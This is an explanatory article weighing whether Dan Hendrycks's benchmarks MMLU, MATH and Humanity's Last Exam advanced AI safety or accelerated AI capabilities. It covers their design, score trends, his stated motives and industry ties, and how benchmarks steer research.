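# Did Dan Hendrycks's capability benchmarks help AI safety or speed up AI progress?

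## What MMLU, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam test

Dan Hendrycks is a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. He led the creation of MMLU (2020), MATH (2021) and Humanity's Last Exam (2025), three widely used tests of what AI models can do. Critics argue that such tests give AI developers a target and so bring dangerous systems sooner, while defenders say forecasters, governments and the public need them to see how fast AI is improving.

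A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks in MMLU, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam are questions with known answers, and the main score is accuracy, the percentage of questions a model gets right. All three are capability benchmarks, which measure how well a model can do something rather than how safely it behaves. A high score on any of them is little evidence that a model is honest or will refuse to help a criminal.

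Researchers often divide a dataset into a training set, which models may learn from, and a test set, which they keep for scoring. They keep the two separate because a model that has already seen a question with its answer can repeat the answer without having the skill being tested. This works only if developers keep the test questions out of their training data, which is difficult once the questions are on the public web, because developers collect enormous amounts of training text there.

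Benchmarks also eventually saturate, meaning that the top models all score too high for the test to distinguish between them. The best models beat the human score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, about a year after its release. They took about as long to beat the human score on SuperGLUE, its harder successor.

### MMLU

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues built MMLU, the benchmark introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), because the existing tests had become too easy and too narrow. Several of those tests covered common sense that almost every child has, while models were already learning from all of Wikipedia and thousands of books. The seven authors worked at UC Berkeley, Columbia, the University of Chicago and the University of Illinois. The Center for AI Safety was founded later, in 2022.

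MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including US history, computer science, law and medicine, at levels from elementary school to professional practice. Graduate and undergraduate students gathered its 15,908 questions by hand from free sources online. Some were practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination or the US medical licensing exam, and others came from undergraduate courses. The quality of the answer key therefore depended largely on whoever wrote the original material.

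One of the easier questions, from high school mathematics, asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and offers the choices 75, 76 (correct), 22 and 23. A harder one, from professional medicine, gives the blood results of a man who has just had thyroid surgery and asks which damaged vessel explains them.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, by giving it a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples and then a question. They counted as its answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability of coming next. Those five examples per subject are almost all the practice material in MMLU, which also has 1,540 questions for adjusting settings and 14,079 for testing. They deliberately left out a large training set because they wanted to measure what a model had absorbed in pretraining, the long first phase of learning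 from general text.

Random guessing on MMLU scores 25%. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 did about that well, and the largest, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), averaged 43.9%. The best score at release, 48.9%, came from UnifiedQA, a much smaller model already trained on other question-answering datasets. GPT-3's scores varied widely by subject, with 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry.

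Workers without special training on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, scored 34.5% on MMLU. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced the test, estimates expert-level accuracy at 89.8%, which later readers often treated as the score to reach. The estimate deserves some caution because no group of experts took the whole exam. It combines the 95th-percentile scores of real test-takers, where these were available, with educated guesses where they were not.

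### MATH

Calculation was one of the clearest weaknesses that MMLU exposed, but MMLU has only a few hundred mathematics questions. Six months later, much the same group published *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2021), which introduced a benchmark of 12,500 problems from American high school competitions such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the harder, invitational AIME. The problems cover seven subjects from prealgebra to precalculus and are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty.

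In a sample problem from MATH, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must find how many different pairs he could choose. The official solution counts one pair of yellows and six pairs of two different colors, for a total of 7. This requires little advanced knowledge. MATH was designed to test whether a model could pick a useful approach out of many and carry it through several steps.

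MATH has no answer choices, so guessing earns almost nothing. The model must write its final answer inside a marked box, and a program compares it with the official answer. Formatting rules let the program treat 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number and ignore stray spaces. This makes grading easy, but a model that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning gets full credit.

Unlike MMLU, MATH has a conventional training set, with 7,500 problems for training and 5,000 for testing. Every problem comes with a worked solution, so models can learn from the steps as well as the answer. Hendrycks and his coauthors also released a 23-gigabyte collection of easier exercises for pretraining.

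When MATH was released, the best model scored 6.9%. It was a version of GPT-2 that had first been trained on extra math exercises. The largest GPT-3 model, which was newer and far bigger, scored 5.2% without that training. Six university students also tried 20 of the test problems, with an hour to work and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. The usual summary that humans score between 40% and 90% is rough, because each of the 20 problems is worth five percentage points.

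Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that if accuracy kept rising with model size at the rate they observed, a model would need about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters to reach 40% on MATH, more than 10<sup>23</sup> times the size of GPT-3. They concluded that real progress would take new algorithms, not just larger models. They also found that models did worse when writing out a solution before giving the answer.

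### Humanity's Last Exam

Hendrycks was running the Center for AI Safety by the time of the third benchmark, which the center made with Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), with Hendrycks as a senior author, released it in January 2025 in *Humanity's Last Exam*. They meant it to be the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind. Closed-ended questions each have one answer that a grader can check. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium published a revised account in *Nature*, titled *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. It dropped the word "final" from the description and mostly used the initials HLE instead of the full name.

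Humanity's Last Exam consists of new questions written by specialists, whereas MMLU and MATH reused existing ones. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and about 14% of the questions include an image. Roughly a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options. The rest require a short exact answer, which another AI model compares with the official one.

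Hummingbirds have a small oval bone on each side of the tail, embedded in the sheet of tendon where a tail muscle attaches. To answer one ecology question in Humanity's Last Exam, a model must give the number of paired tendons this bone supports. Very few people could answer it, and the organizers tried to make sure that a web search would not help.

Questions for Humanity's Last Exam had to be too hard for the leading models of the time before human reviewers saw them. The submission system tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and tested text-only questions on two more OpenAI models. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped refine these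 and narrow them to 6,000 candidates, from which organizers and experts chose the final set.

The reviewers did not have to verify every solution in full, so the organizers paid the public to report errors after the launch. They also removed questions that a model could answer with a search engine but not without one. The first release had 3,000 questions. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, the public set shrank from 2,700 questions to 2,500 in April 2025. The organizers also keep a private set to detect models that have memorized the public one.

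The filter strongly affects what the early scores mean. Suppose a model can answer 40 out of 100 questions that professors consider hard. If those 40 are removed, the model scores zero on the remaining 60, though it knows as much as before. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". The models used for filtering scored above zero only because their answers vary from one run to the next and some of their multiple-choice guesses are correct. For the same reason, the two organizations warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

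Still, the filter cannot fully explain the low scores, because models that played no part in it also did badly. DeepSeek R1 got 8.5% on the text-only questions, about the same as o1, which was used in the filter. Claude 4 Sonnet, which came out months after the exam, got 7.8%. These models may, however, share blind spots with the ones used for filtering.

### Scores from release to late 2026

When Humanity's Last Exam appeared, a little over four years after MMLU, the best models already scored above 90% on MMLU, higher than the estimate for experts. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI count MATH among the saturated benchmarks too, and models reached high scores on it with far fewer than 10<sup>35</sup> parameters. The finding about written-out solutions no longer holds for newer "reasoning models", which produce long working before they answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, their accuracy rises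 with the length of that working up to about 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), then falls.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen faster than scores on MMLU did. The first eight rows below come from the *Nature* paper. The last two come from the *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, as of August 2026.

| Model | Score | Questions |
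|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | full exam |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | full exam |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | full exam |
| o1 | 8.0% | full exam |
| DeepSeek R1 | 8.5% | text only |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | full exam |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | full exam |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | full exam |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54.9% | text only |
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | text only |

The top score on the full exam, including image questions, was 54.8%, plus or minus two points, on the Scale Labs leaderboard in late November 2026. Less than two years earlier, the best score was under 10%. It is hard to tell how much of the gain reflects skill, because developers have had access to the public questions since January 2025. A private set of questions is meant to settle this, but Scale publishes no scores on it.

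Models taking the exam must also state their confidence in each answer, and progress here has been slower. The organizers report a calibration error, which measures the typical gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. GPT-4o's error was 89 points, which means it was nearly always confident in a wrong answer. GPT-5's was 50, and the model at the top of Scale's leaderboard in November still had an error of 39.

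The original exam is not yet saturated by the definition above. The top model on Scale's leaderboard is eight points ahead of the next and 45 points short of a perfect score, though the real room for improvement may be smaller because experts dispute some of the official answers. Even so, testers have begun to move on from the exam. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's guide to its methods, now lists it as a legacy evaluation, along with MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer choices.

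The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have produced two successors to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). They keep correcting the first, HLE-Rolling, and in September 2026 they replaced some of its easy questions with harder ones from the held-back set. The second, HLE-Diamond, is a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) added HLE-Diamond to its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks. It makes up a tenth of the index.

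Claude Opus 5.5 led on HLE-Diamond with 68%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 60%. These scores are not comparable with those in the table, because the questions differ. The test still separates models well, with Kimi K3.1 Pro scoring 37%. Artificial Analysis counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone may download, though its developer had not yet released the weights. Opus 5.5 and Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions, so most of the remaining difficulty for the strongest models lies in specialist facts like those in the hummingbird question. The October ranking may already be out of date, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts it at 65 on the overall index, seven points above Opus 5.5's October score.

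## Why Hendrycks says he built them

Hendrycks explained how the three tests came about in a September 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, titled *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*. He was describing his motives for MMLU and MATH in hindsight, since MMLU was then four years old and MATH three and a half. Humanity's Last Exam was still a plan, and he hoped to announce the competition for questions that week.

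### His reasons for each test

Before MMLU, Hendrycks saw new tests of language understanding "dying" every few months. Researchers kept looking for points of grammar or meaning that models would get wrong, but the models kept improving. He concluded that models had a good grasp of basic English and that the tests didn't measure most of what the models could do.

The same was happening with tests of common sense, though Hendrycks thinks academics were slow to admit it. A language model could predict that a lit match might set fire to a pile of leaves, but anyone who called this common sense risked being scolded for overclaiming. Hendrycks traces the caution to the "AI winter", when interest and funding collapsed after inflated promises. He thinks this caution is one reason ChatGPT surprised the world.

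MMLU grew out of a benchmark of ethical understanding that Hendrycks was making. Models were starting to do fairly well on it, so he wanted trickier cases and thought of tort and criminal law. He collected legal questions, about 2,000 by his recollection, which were hard for models. He then thought of adding almost any other exam that people take. "We copy and pasted lots of data for a month," he told The Cognitive Revolution.

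Hendrycks says language researchers disliked MMLU because they feared it would reward models for memorizing everything online instead of learning how English works. Both they and the later critics who said MMLU sped up AI assumed that a popular test changes what developers work on.

MATH followed from MMLU, on which models had done much worse in science and mathematics than in other subjects.

Hendrycks made Humanity's Last Exam partly because it had become harder to find people who could write difficult enough questions. In a year and a half of collecting data, he had gone from online gig workers to graduate students and then to professors. He found it difficult to get a large dataset from a small group of experts, in virology for example, so he decided to ask many experts for one or two questions each. He also thought AI might win gold medals in every academic Olympiad in 2025, so the questions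 had to be harder than Olympiad problems. He correctly predicted that the first scores would be between zero and 10%.

Hendrycks also wanted a test large enough to compare models properly. He complained that scores on GPQA, an earlier test with only about 500 graduate-level science questions, could swing by five points either way between runs.

In the interview, Hendrycks roughly agreed with Elon Musk, whose company xAI he was advising, that MMLU was basically an undergraduate-level test. A New York Times column, reprinted in The Star as *When AI passes this test, look out* (2025), later presented the new exam as a reason to be nervous about AI, because some very smart people were struggling to write tests that AI could not pass.

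### Scientific reasons and safety reasons

Most of these reasons are scientific. The old tests no longer separated the models, so researchers needed harder ones. The 2020 MMLU paper made the same complaint, so Hendrycks did not invent it afterwards. The story about ethics connects MMLU to safety work, but it mainly explains where the legal questions came from and gives no reason to think that a 57-subject exam would make AI safer. His remark about ChatGPT comes closer, since it suggests that poor measurement left people unprepared, but he made it almost two years after ChatGPT came out.

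Hendrycks distinguishes safety work from capabilities work. In 2016, in the first week of his first internship, he came up with GELU, a small mathematical function for neural networks. He says nearly every leading language model now uses it or a close variant. He calls GELU capabilities work, which he did to show he could learn the trade, and says he has focused on safety research since. MMLU and MATH came later, so by his account they count as safety research.

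His most explicit safety argument concerns a different kind of test he was also planning, made up of puzzles in the style of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test in which people complete a visual pattern. A program would generate patterns that have a simplest answer but are too hard for humans to solve. Suppose, he said, that the world decided AI could safely become three or ten times more efficient each year, but not a hundred times. Enforcing that limit would require measuring the yearly gain. Once models are better than people at a task, a test that people can solve may no longer show differences between models, so harder questions would be needed.

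Only part of this argument applies to Humanity's Last Exam. Specialists who know the answers wrote its questions, so the exam can track models up to the level of those specialists in each field but not far beyond it.

The interviewer also asked whether the maker of a benchmark has a duty to lead the field in a good direction. Hendrycks said some tests should not be used for hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing a model and keeping whatever raises its score. His example was a planned test of virus-making skill that would show a model a photograph of a laboratory, state a goal and ask for the next step. He wanted scores on it to stay low because a model that did well could help someone make a weapon.

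He also worried about benchmarks that would reward cybercrime, such as one that instructs an AI to make money online. He admitted that the field, himself included, had not thought much about the ethics of benchmarks, because chatbots could do little harm. His examples of skills to keep low did not include general knowledge or mathematics.

### His ties to AI companies

Hendrycks was advising two AI companies when Humanity's Last Exam came out, which raises the question of whether he had other motives. *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI* (Peters and Roth, 2023) reported the first appointment in July 2023. According to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*, he expected Musk's wealth to make xAI a leading developer, and he preferred to be there advising on safety. He took a salary of $1 a year and no equity.

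The other company was Scale AI, his partner on the exam. Goldman reported in November 2024 that he had become an advisor there (*Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*). Hendrycks told her that the role paid $12 a year, again without equity, and that he and the company had already worked together for a year on research and model testing.

Sums like these rule out pay as a motive. Influence and access are harder to rule out, and Scale, which supplies training data, may profit from interest in harder tasks. Hendrycks had faced a conflict-of-interest complaint before, because he helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024 while he owned a stake in Gray Swan AI, which makes tools for auditing AI models. Critics said the bill would create business for such tools. He replied that he would give up the stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser, as Goldman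 also reported.

SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor page on a Singapore government site, still listed Hendrycks as xAI's safety adviser in April 2025. He reportedly said in November 2026 that he no longer advised AI companies. That month his center organized a public statement against Anthropic, an xAI competitor. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. Critics of Hendrycks's benchmarks make a similar but milder charge against him, that he warns about powerful AI while helping to bring it closer.

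### His rule against capabilities externalities

In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside published a standard for judging that charge in "Pragmatic AI Safety", a series of posts on how to choose safety research. They warned about capabilities externalities, side effects of safety work that make AI more capable and so may bring dangerous AI sooner. They considered it unwise to reduce some risks by increasing others in this way.

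They used "capabilities" to mean general ones, including prediction, classification, efficiency, data compression, following clear instructions, helpfulness, reasoning, planning, doing research and recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI). They left out specialized uses such as climate modeling.

One of Hendrycks and Woodside's examples comes from image recognition. A safe system should notice when an image is unlike anything it has learned from, a skill called anomaly detection. Models that classify ordinary images more accurately also tend to be better at this, so a team can report a safety gain when it has only built a better classifier. By extending this trend, they estimated that even a perfect classifier would score only about 88% on a measure of anomaly detection where guessing scores 50%. They wanted safety researchers to improve anomaly detection by more than better classification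 alone would.

Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika addressed the same problem in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which discusses how naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire and proposes a worksheet that researchers could attach to a paper to explain its effect on existential risk. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a chapter of Hendrycks's AI safety textbook, includes similar advice for safety researchers to watch for their work's side effects on AI capabilities.

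His Center for AI Safety turned the idea into a rule, stating on its *Research Projects* page that it does not pursue research that improves safety by improving a model's general capabilities. On the same page, the center says it aims to develop "foundational benchmarks" and lists Humanity's Last Exam, labeled a "Capability Benchmark", under research that makes existing AI systems safer. The list goes back to 2016 and includes Hendrycks's ethics benchmark from August 2020, but not MMLU or MATH.

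### Measuring safety against capability

A rule like this needs a way to tell safety gains from capability gains. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed one. Hendrycks is the last of its 12 authors. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting a capability improvement as a safety advance.

They began with 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH. They put all the benchmarks on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that none would count for more just because its scores were more spread out. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted combination of the 12 scores along which the models differed most:

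capability score = w<sub>1</sub>z<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>z<sub>2</sub> + ... + w<sub>12</sub>z<sub>12</sub>

Each z is a model's rescaled result on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, a large model, scored 4.85, while the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56. The score alone accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the models' benchmark results.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models on a safety benchmark and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% would mean the order was the same on both, and a negative one would mean that more capable models tend to be less safe by that measure. The team treated anything under 40% as low.

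Two popular tests of alignment, here meaning how well models give people what they want, had high correlations with the capability score. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which an AI model grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which members of the public vote between two anonymous models. Their correlations with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, were almost the same, at 79.8% and 61.5%. A developer could therefore expect to do better on both tests by training a bigger model, without any new work on safety.

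For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so MT-Bench looks more like a capability test than many capability tests do. The comparison is slightly unfair because a score that combines 12 tests is less noisy than any one of them, so correlations with it tend to be higher.

The paper recommends reporting how strongly new safety benchmarks correlate with capabilities. It also warns that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since a test unrelated to capabilities could measure nothing useful.

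### Do the benchmarks break his own rule?

The 2022 list of general capabilities includes reasoning, which MATH is meant to test. "Pragmatic AI Safety" also recommends designing metrics as a way for a researcher to have a large effect. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that without a metric, people find it hard to make progress in an area or even to know whether they have made any. They wrote that a metric makes progress easier and can steer a great deal of resources toward whatever it emphasizes.

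They were advising people who work on safety, but the mechanism should work for any subject. If a new test of honesty draws talent and money into making models honest, a new test of mathematics should do the same for mathematical ability. Hendrycks seems to accept that MMLU had some influence of this kind. He told The Cognitive Revolution that once models had saturated it, it would "cease to be a guide for frontier development".

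MMLU and MATH came out before the 2022 posts, so he did not break a rule he had already published. This helps his case a little, but Humanity's Last Exam came out after the posts.

Hendrycks and Woodside also cautioned against worrying about every indirect effect. They pointed out that any public discussion of AI risk might attract investment to AI, and that staying silent for that reason would be self-defeating. This is a fair point about small effects, but they described the steering effect of a metric as large.

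A better defense is that the Center's rule is about research that makes models safer by making them more capable, and a benchmark doesn't change any model by itself. Researchers also need capability benchmarks to apply the rule. If a new training method raises a model's safety score by ten points, they need a capability score to tell whether the method made the model safer or only more capable.

Hendrycks has made part of this argument himself. The 2022 posts recommend that researchers measure a method's effect on capabilities instead of trusting intuition, and *Safetywashing* does this partly with MMLU and MATH. In another example, the Center for AI Safety reports that larger models were more accurate but no more honest on MASK, its 2025 honesty benchmark. Researchers could see this only because they measured accuracy and honesty separately. However, the claim that this argument justifies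 creating MMLU and MATH is an inference from these works.

*Safetywashing* shows that safety researchers need some capability benchmarks, but they did not necessarily have to build more. Other people made 10 of its 12 tests. Since capability scores tend to rise and fall together, dropping the other two, MMLU and MATH, would probably have changed the ranking of the models only slightly. But several of those 10 test common sense, and Hendrycks saw models saturate tests of that kind quickly.

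The defense works better for MMLU, which has almost no practice material, than for MATH, whose training problems and worked solutions can directly improve a model. In the 2024 interview, Hendrycks said that developers were training on those problems and that this was fine. He guessed that collecting a similar set would cost them several million dollars. He thought the training taught models the format of the test, but this still uses the dataset for more than measurement.

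Humanity's Last Exam has no official training set. It also measures models' calibration error, which is a safety measure by Hendrycks's definitions. The 2022 posts divide truthfulness into accuracy, which they class as a capability, and calibration and honesty, which they class as safety goals.

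## How a public benchmark can speed up AI development

A benchmark can speed up AI development only through what people do in response to it. MMLU, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam could have brought powerful AI closer in four ways: people could have used them to choose methods, trained models on their questions, taken up research topics because of them, or used the scores to raise money.

### The critics' case

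Most of the public criticism comes from comment threads on AI safety forums, where people argue briefly and seldom cite evidence. In a discussion of errors in Humanity's Last Exam, one commenter wrote that benchmarks had been a core way to improve AI for more than ten years. On this view, measuring capabilities is at best a distraction from making superhuman AI safe. The critics mainly wanted safety researchers to spend their time on something more useful. They did not expect a boycott to slow AI much, since someone else would build the tests.

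One objection specific to Humanity's Last Exam is that AI companies want their models to answer hard academic questions, so they have a reason to compete over it. They have little reason to compete over a test of bioweapons skills. Commenters who disagreed about other benchmarks accepted that a general exam gives companies more reason to compete.

The remaining arguments concern capability benchmarks in general. In another thread, someone asked how such benchmarks count as safety work at all. They were asking mostly about tests of programming and machine learning research, which developers who want to automate AI research can use to find their models' weaknesses. In a third discussion, a commenter argued that publishing a hard, meaningful test advances AI more than publishing a technique that does well on it. The examples were ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and FrontierMath, a set of very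 hard mathematics problems. High scores on them suggested to other developers that OpenAI was right to let models reason for longer before answering. Hendrycks made neither test, and these debates hardly mention MMLU or MATH.

A model may score higher only because it has memorized the answers, so a higher score doesn't always mean AI development has sped up. The critics' case holds only if models learn something general from benchmarks or if benchmarks help people find better ways to build models.

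### Choosing between methods

Suppose a developer tries a new way of filtering training data and the model's score rises from 50% to 52%. Whether this means anything depends partly on the number of questions. If they are a random sample of the questions one could have asked, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. At a score of 50%, the margin is about ±4.4 points for 500 questions, ±2.0 for the 2,500 in Humanity's Last Exam and ±0.8 for the roughly 14,000 test questions in MMLU. A two-point gain would be invisible on the smallest of these tests and probably real on MMLU. (The formula is for a single score. Comparing two models adds their errors together, although some of the error cancels when both answer the same questions.)

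The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Successful language model evals*, recommends at least 1,000 questions, because researchers dislike a test whose score jumps around while they train a model. Hendrycks wanted a large exam so that he could compare finished models precisely, but the same precision helps developers compare methods. However, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on how the field judges research, chance differences between training runs can be larger than the gains researchers report, and adding questions does not reduce those differences.

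In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues used MMLU to choose methods in this way. They worked at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, and wanted to turn Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into good training text. They trained over 70 small models, changing only the data within each experiment, and compared them on eight benchmarks, including MMLU. In one round they tried 16 new filters and kept three, which together raised the combined score by about 1%. To save time, they used only 1,000 questions from each large benchmark, which gave MMLU a margin of error of about ±3 points and removed most of the advantage of its size.

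The same team then made FineWeb-Edu, a smaller set of educational pages. They had Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, trained a classifier to imitate the ratings and kept pages that scored at least 3. They chose that cutoff to balance scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, like MMLU, against scores on other tests. With the same amount of training, the filter raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37%. It also raised the score on ARC, an older set of science questions, from 46% to 57%, so the team would have noticed the benefit without MMLU. Large companies already knew the idea, since the developers of Llama 3 and Phi-3 had used such filters on their private data.

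*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) made MMLU one of three main measures in a contest to build better training data. MMLU was of little use in early experiments that compared data filters using briefly trained models with 7 billion parameters, because the scores were between 24% and 29%, about what guessing would give. A combined score on 22 tasks, chosen because they give a steady signal even for small models, separated the filters much better. MMLU became informative with more training, when the choice of filter could move the score from 35% to 44%.

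DataComp-LM produced a training dataset that brought a model to 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, with less than a sixth of the compute. Hendrycks expected this kind of use to continue, telling The Cognitive Revolution that even after the best models saturated MMLU, people could use it to look for ways to get a higher score with less compute. Efficiency is one of the general capabilities he listed in 2022.

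*SmolLM2* (2025), a paper describing a small model, later compared mixtures of the two datasets on MMLU and several other tests, and settled on 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DataComp-LM data.

These cases show that developers use MMLU to choose methods, but they suggest that its contribution was modest, because other tests supported the same choices. The cases also come from open projects. Defenders of capability benchmarks reply that the leading companies have private tests and don't need public ones. This is plausible, since a company that can pay to train a frontier model can also pay for its own tests. The reply is weaker for universities and smaller developers, which rely on public tests and publish methods that anyone can copy.

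### Practice material for models

MATH can help developers more directly because it includes 7,500 training problems. OpenAI used them in a large project described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023). A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to MATH problems, one step per line, and human workers marked each step as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The team then trained a second model on these labels to estimate the chance that a step is right.

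A solution's score is the product of the chances that each step is right. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance, the solution scores 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. For every test problem, the team generated many solutions and submitted the one with the highest score. This solved 78% of the problems.

The 800,000 labels covered about 12,000 problems, almost all of MATH. The team moved 4,500 problems from the test set into the training data and kept only 500 for testing. The step checker also worked on recent Advanced Placement and AMC exams, which OpenAI's model could not have seen in pretraining. The solutions it picked were correct 73% of the time, against 64% for a checker trained on final answers alone and 61% for taking the most common answer. Training on MATH had therefore helped it on other problems, which is what the critics fear.

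Lightman and his coauthors also saw a safety benefit. A model trained only on final answers may learn to reach them by bad reasoning, while feedback on each step rewards reasoning that people have approved. OpenAI released its step labels, and *LeanPRM* (2026) still treats them as the main example of step checking based on human labels. Newer methods generate the labels automatically, for example by having a model finish a solution many times from a given step and counting how often it gets the right answer.

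However, the first big jump on MATH did not require training on the benchmark's own problems. In 2022, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues introduced Google's Minerva in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, raising the best published score from 6.9% to 50.3%. They trained PaLM, an existing model, further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers, and used only four of MATH's training problems, as examples in the prompt. Minerva scored 33.6% with a single attempt per problem, and 50.3% when they sampled 64 solutions per problem and took the most common answer.

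The Google team also tried training Minerva on the MATH problems and saw no improvement, although the same training helped PaLM significantly. This suggests that the problems help most when a model has seen little mathematics, and that a company with enough good mathematical text can do without them. The team checked whether Minerva had memorized MATH and found little evidence that it had.

Still, MATH was a good way to measure the effect of the new training data. The table compares the largest PaLM and Minerva models, and most of the scores are based on one attempt per question.

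| Test | PaLM | Minerva | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8.8% | 33.6% | 24.8 |
| University science problems collected by Google | 7.1% | 17.6% | 10.5 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics subjects | 58.7% | 63.9% | 5.2 |
| GSM8K | 56.5% | 58.8% | 2.3 |

Judging by these figures, GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that OpenAI released in 2021, was a poor substitute for MATH, although defenders often cite it as a public alternative. A team with only GSM8K might have concluded that the extra mathematical text barely helped the largest model. But the 272 problems that Google collected for this project also showed a clear gain, which supports the argument that large companies can write the tests they need.

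Minerva's success prompted others to imitate it. Google did not release the training data, so *OpenWebMath* (2023) built an open alternative with 14.7 billion tokens of mathematical text. The Chinese company DeepSeek used more text in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which presents its MATH score as a main result. According to the review *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), DeepSeek's model scored 51.7% with only 7 billion parameters, thanks to 120 billion tokens of mathematical web text and a new training method called GRPO. In GRPO, a model produces a group of answers to the same question, and training favors those that score above the group's average. This saves memory because it doesn't need a separate network to predict scores.

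In 2025, DeepSeek used GRPO, a method it had first shown to work largely on MATH, to train R1, its general-purpose reasoning model. It is much harder to tell how far the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 depend on MATH's own problems, because most leading developers do not publish their training data. By then, developers could also generate large numbers of problems themselves. Hendrycks said in 2024 that models had improved at mathematics over the previous year through "targeted synthetic data creation", meaning that developers used AI to write practice material for that skill.

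There is strong evidence that MATH sped up AI development this way, but almost none that MMLU or Humanity's Last Exam did. MMLU has almost no practice questions. Developers could train on the public questions of Humanity's Last Exam, but 2,500 questions across many specialties are unlikely to teach a model much, and training on them would mainly make the test's scores unreliable.

### Steering research

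A popular benchmark can also change what people work on. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces this to the 1980s, when the US defense research agency DARPA had grown tired of paying for AI projects without measurable results. DARPA began holding contests in which teams tested their speech recognition systems on the same unseen recordings. The winner was to get the grant, and all the teams had to share their methods.

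In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical system won decisively. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering", and years of debate had not settled which approach was better. Koch and Peterson argue that AI's most dramatic progress came after the field adopted benchmarking, and largely because of it.

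Others think the same about ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images used in a competition that a neural network won in 2012. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without such benchmarks, researchers might have taken many more years to embrace deep learning. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls the deep learning revolution "a triumph for the benchmarking enterprise".

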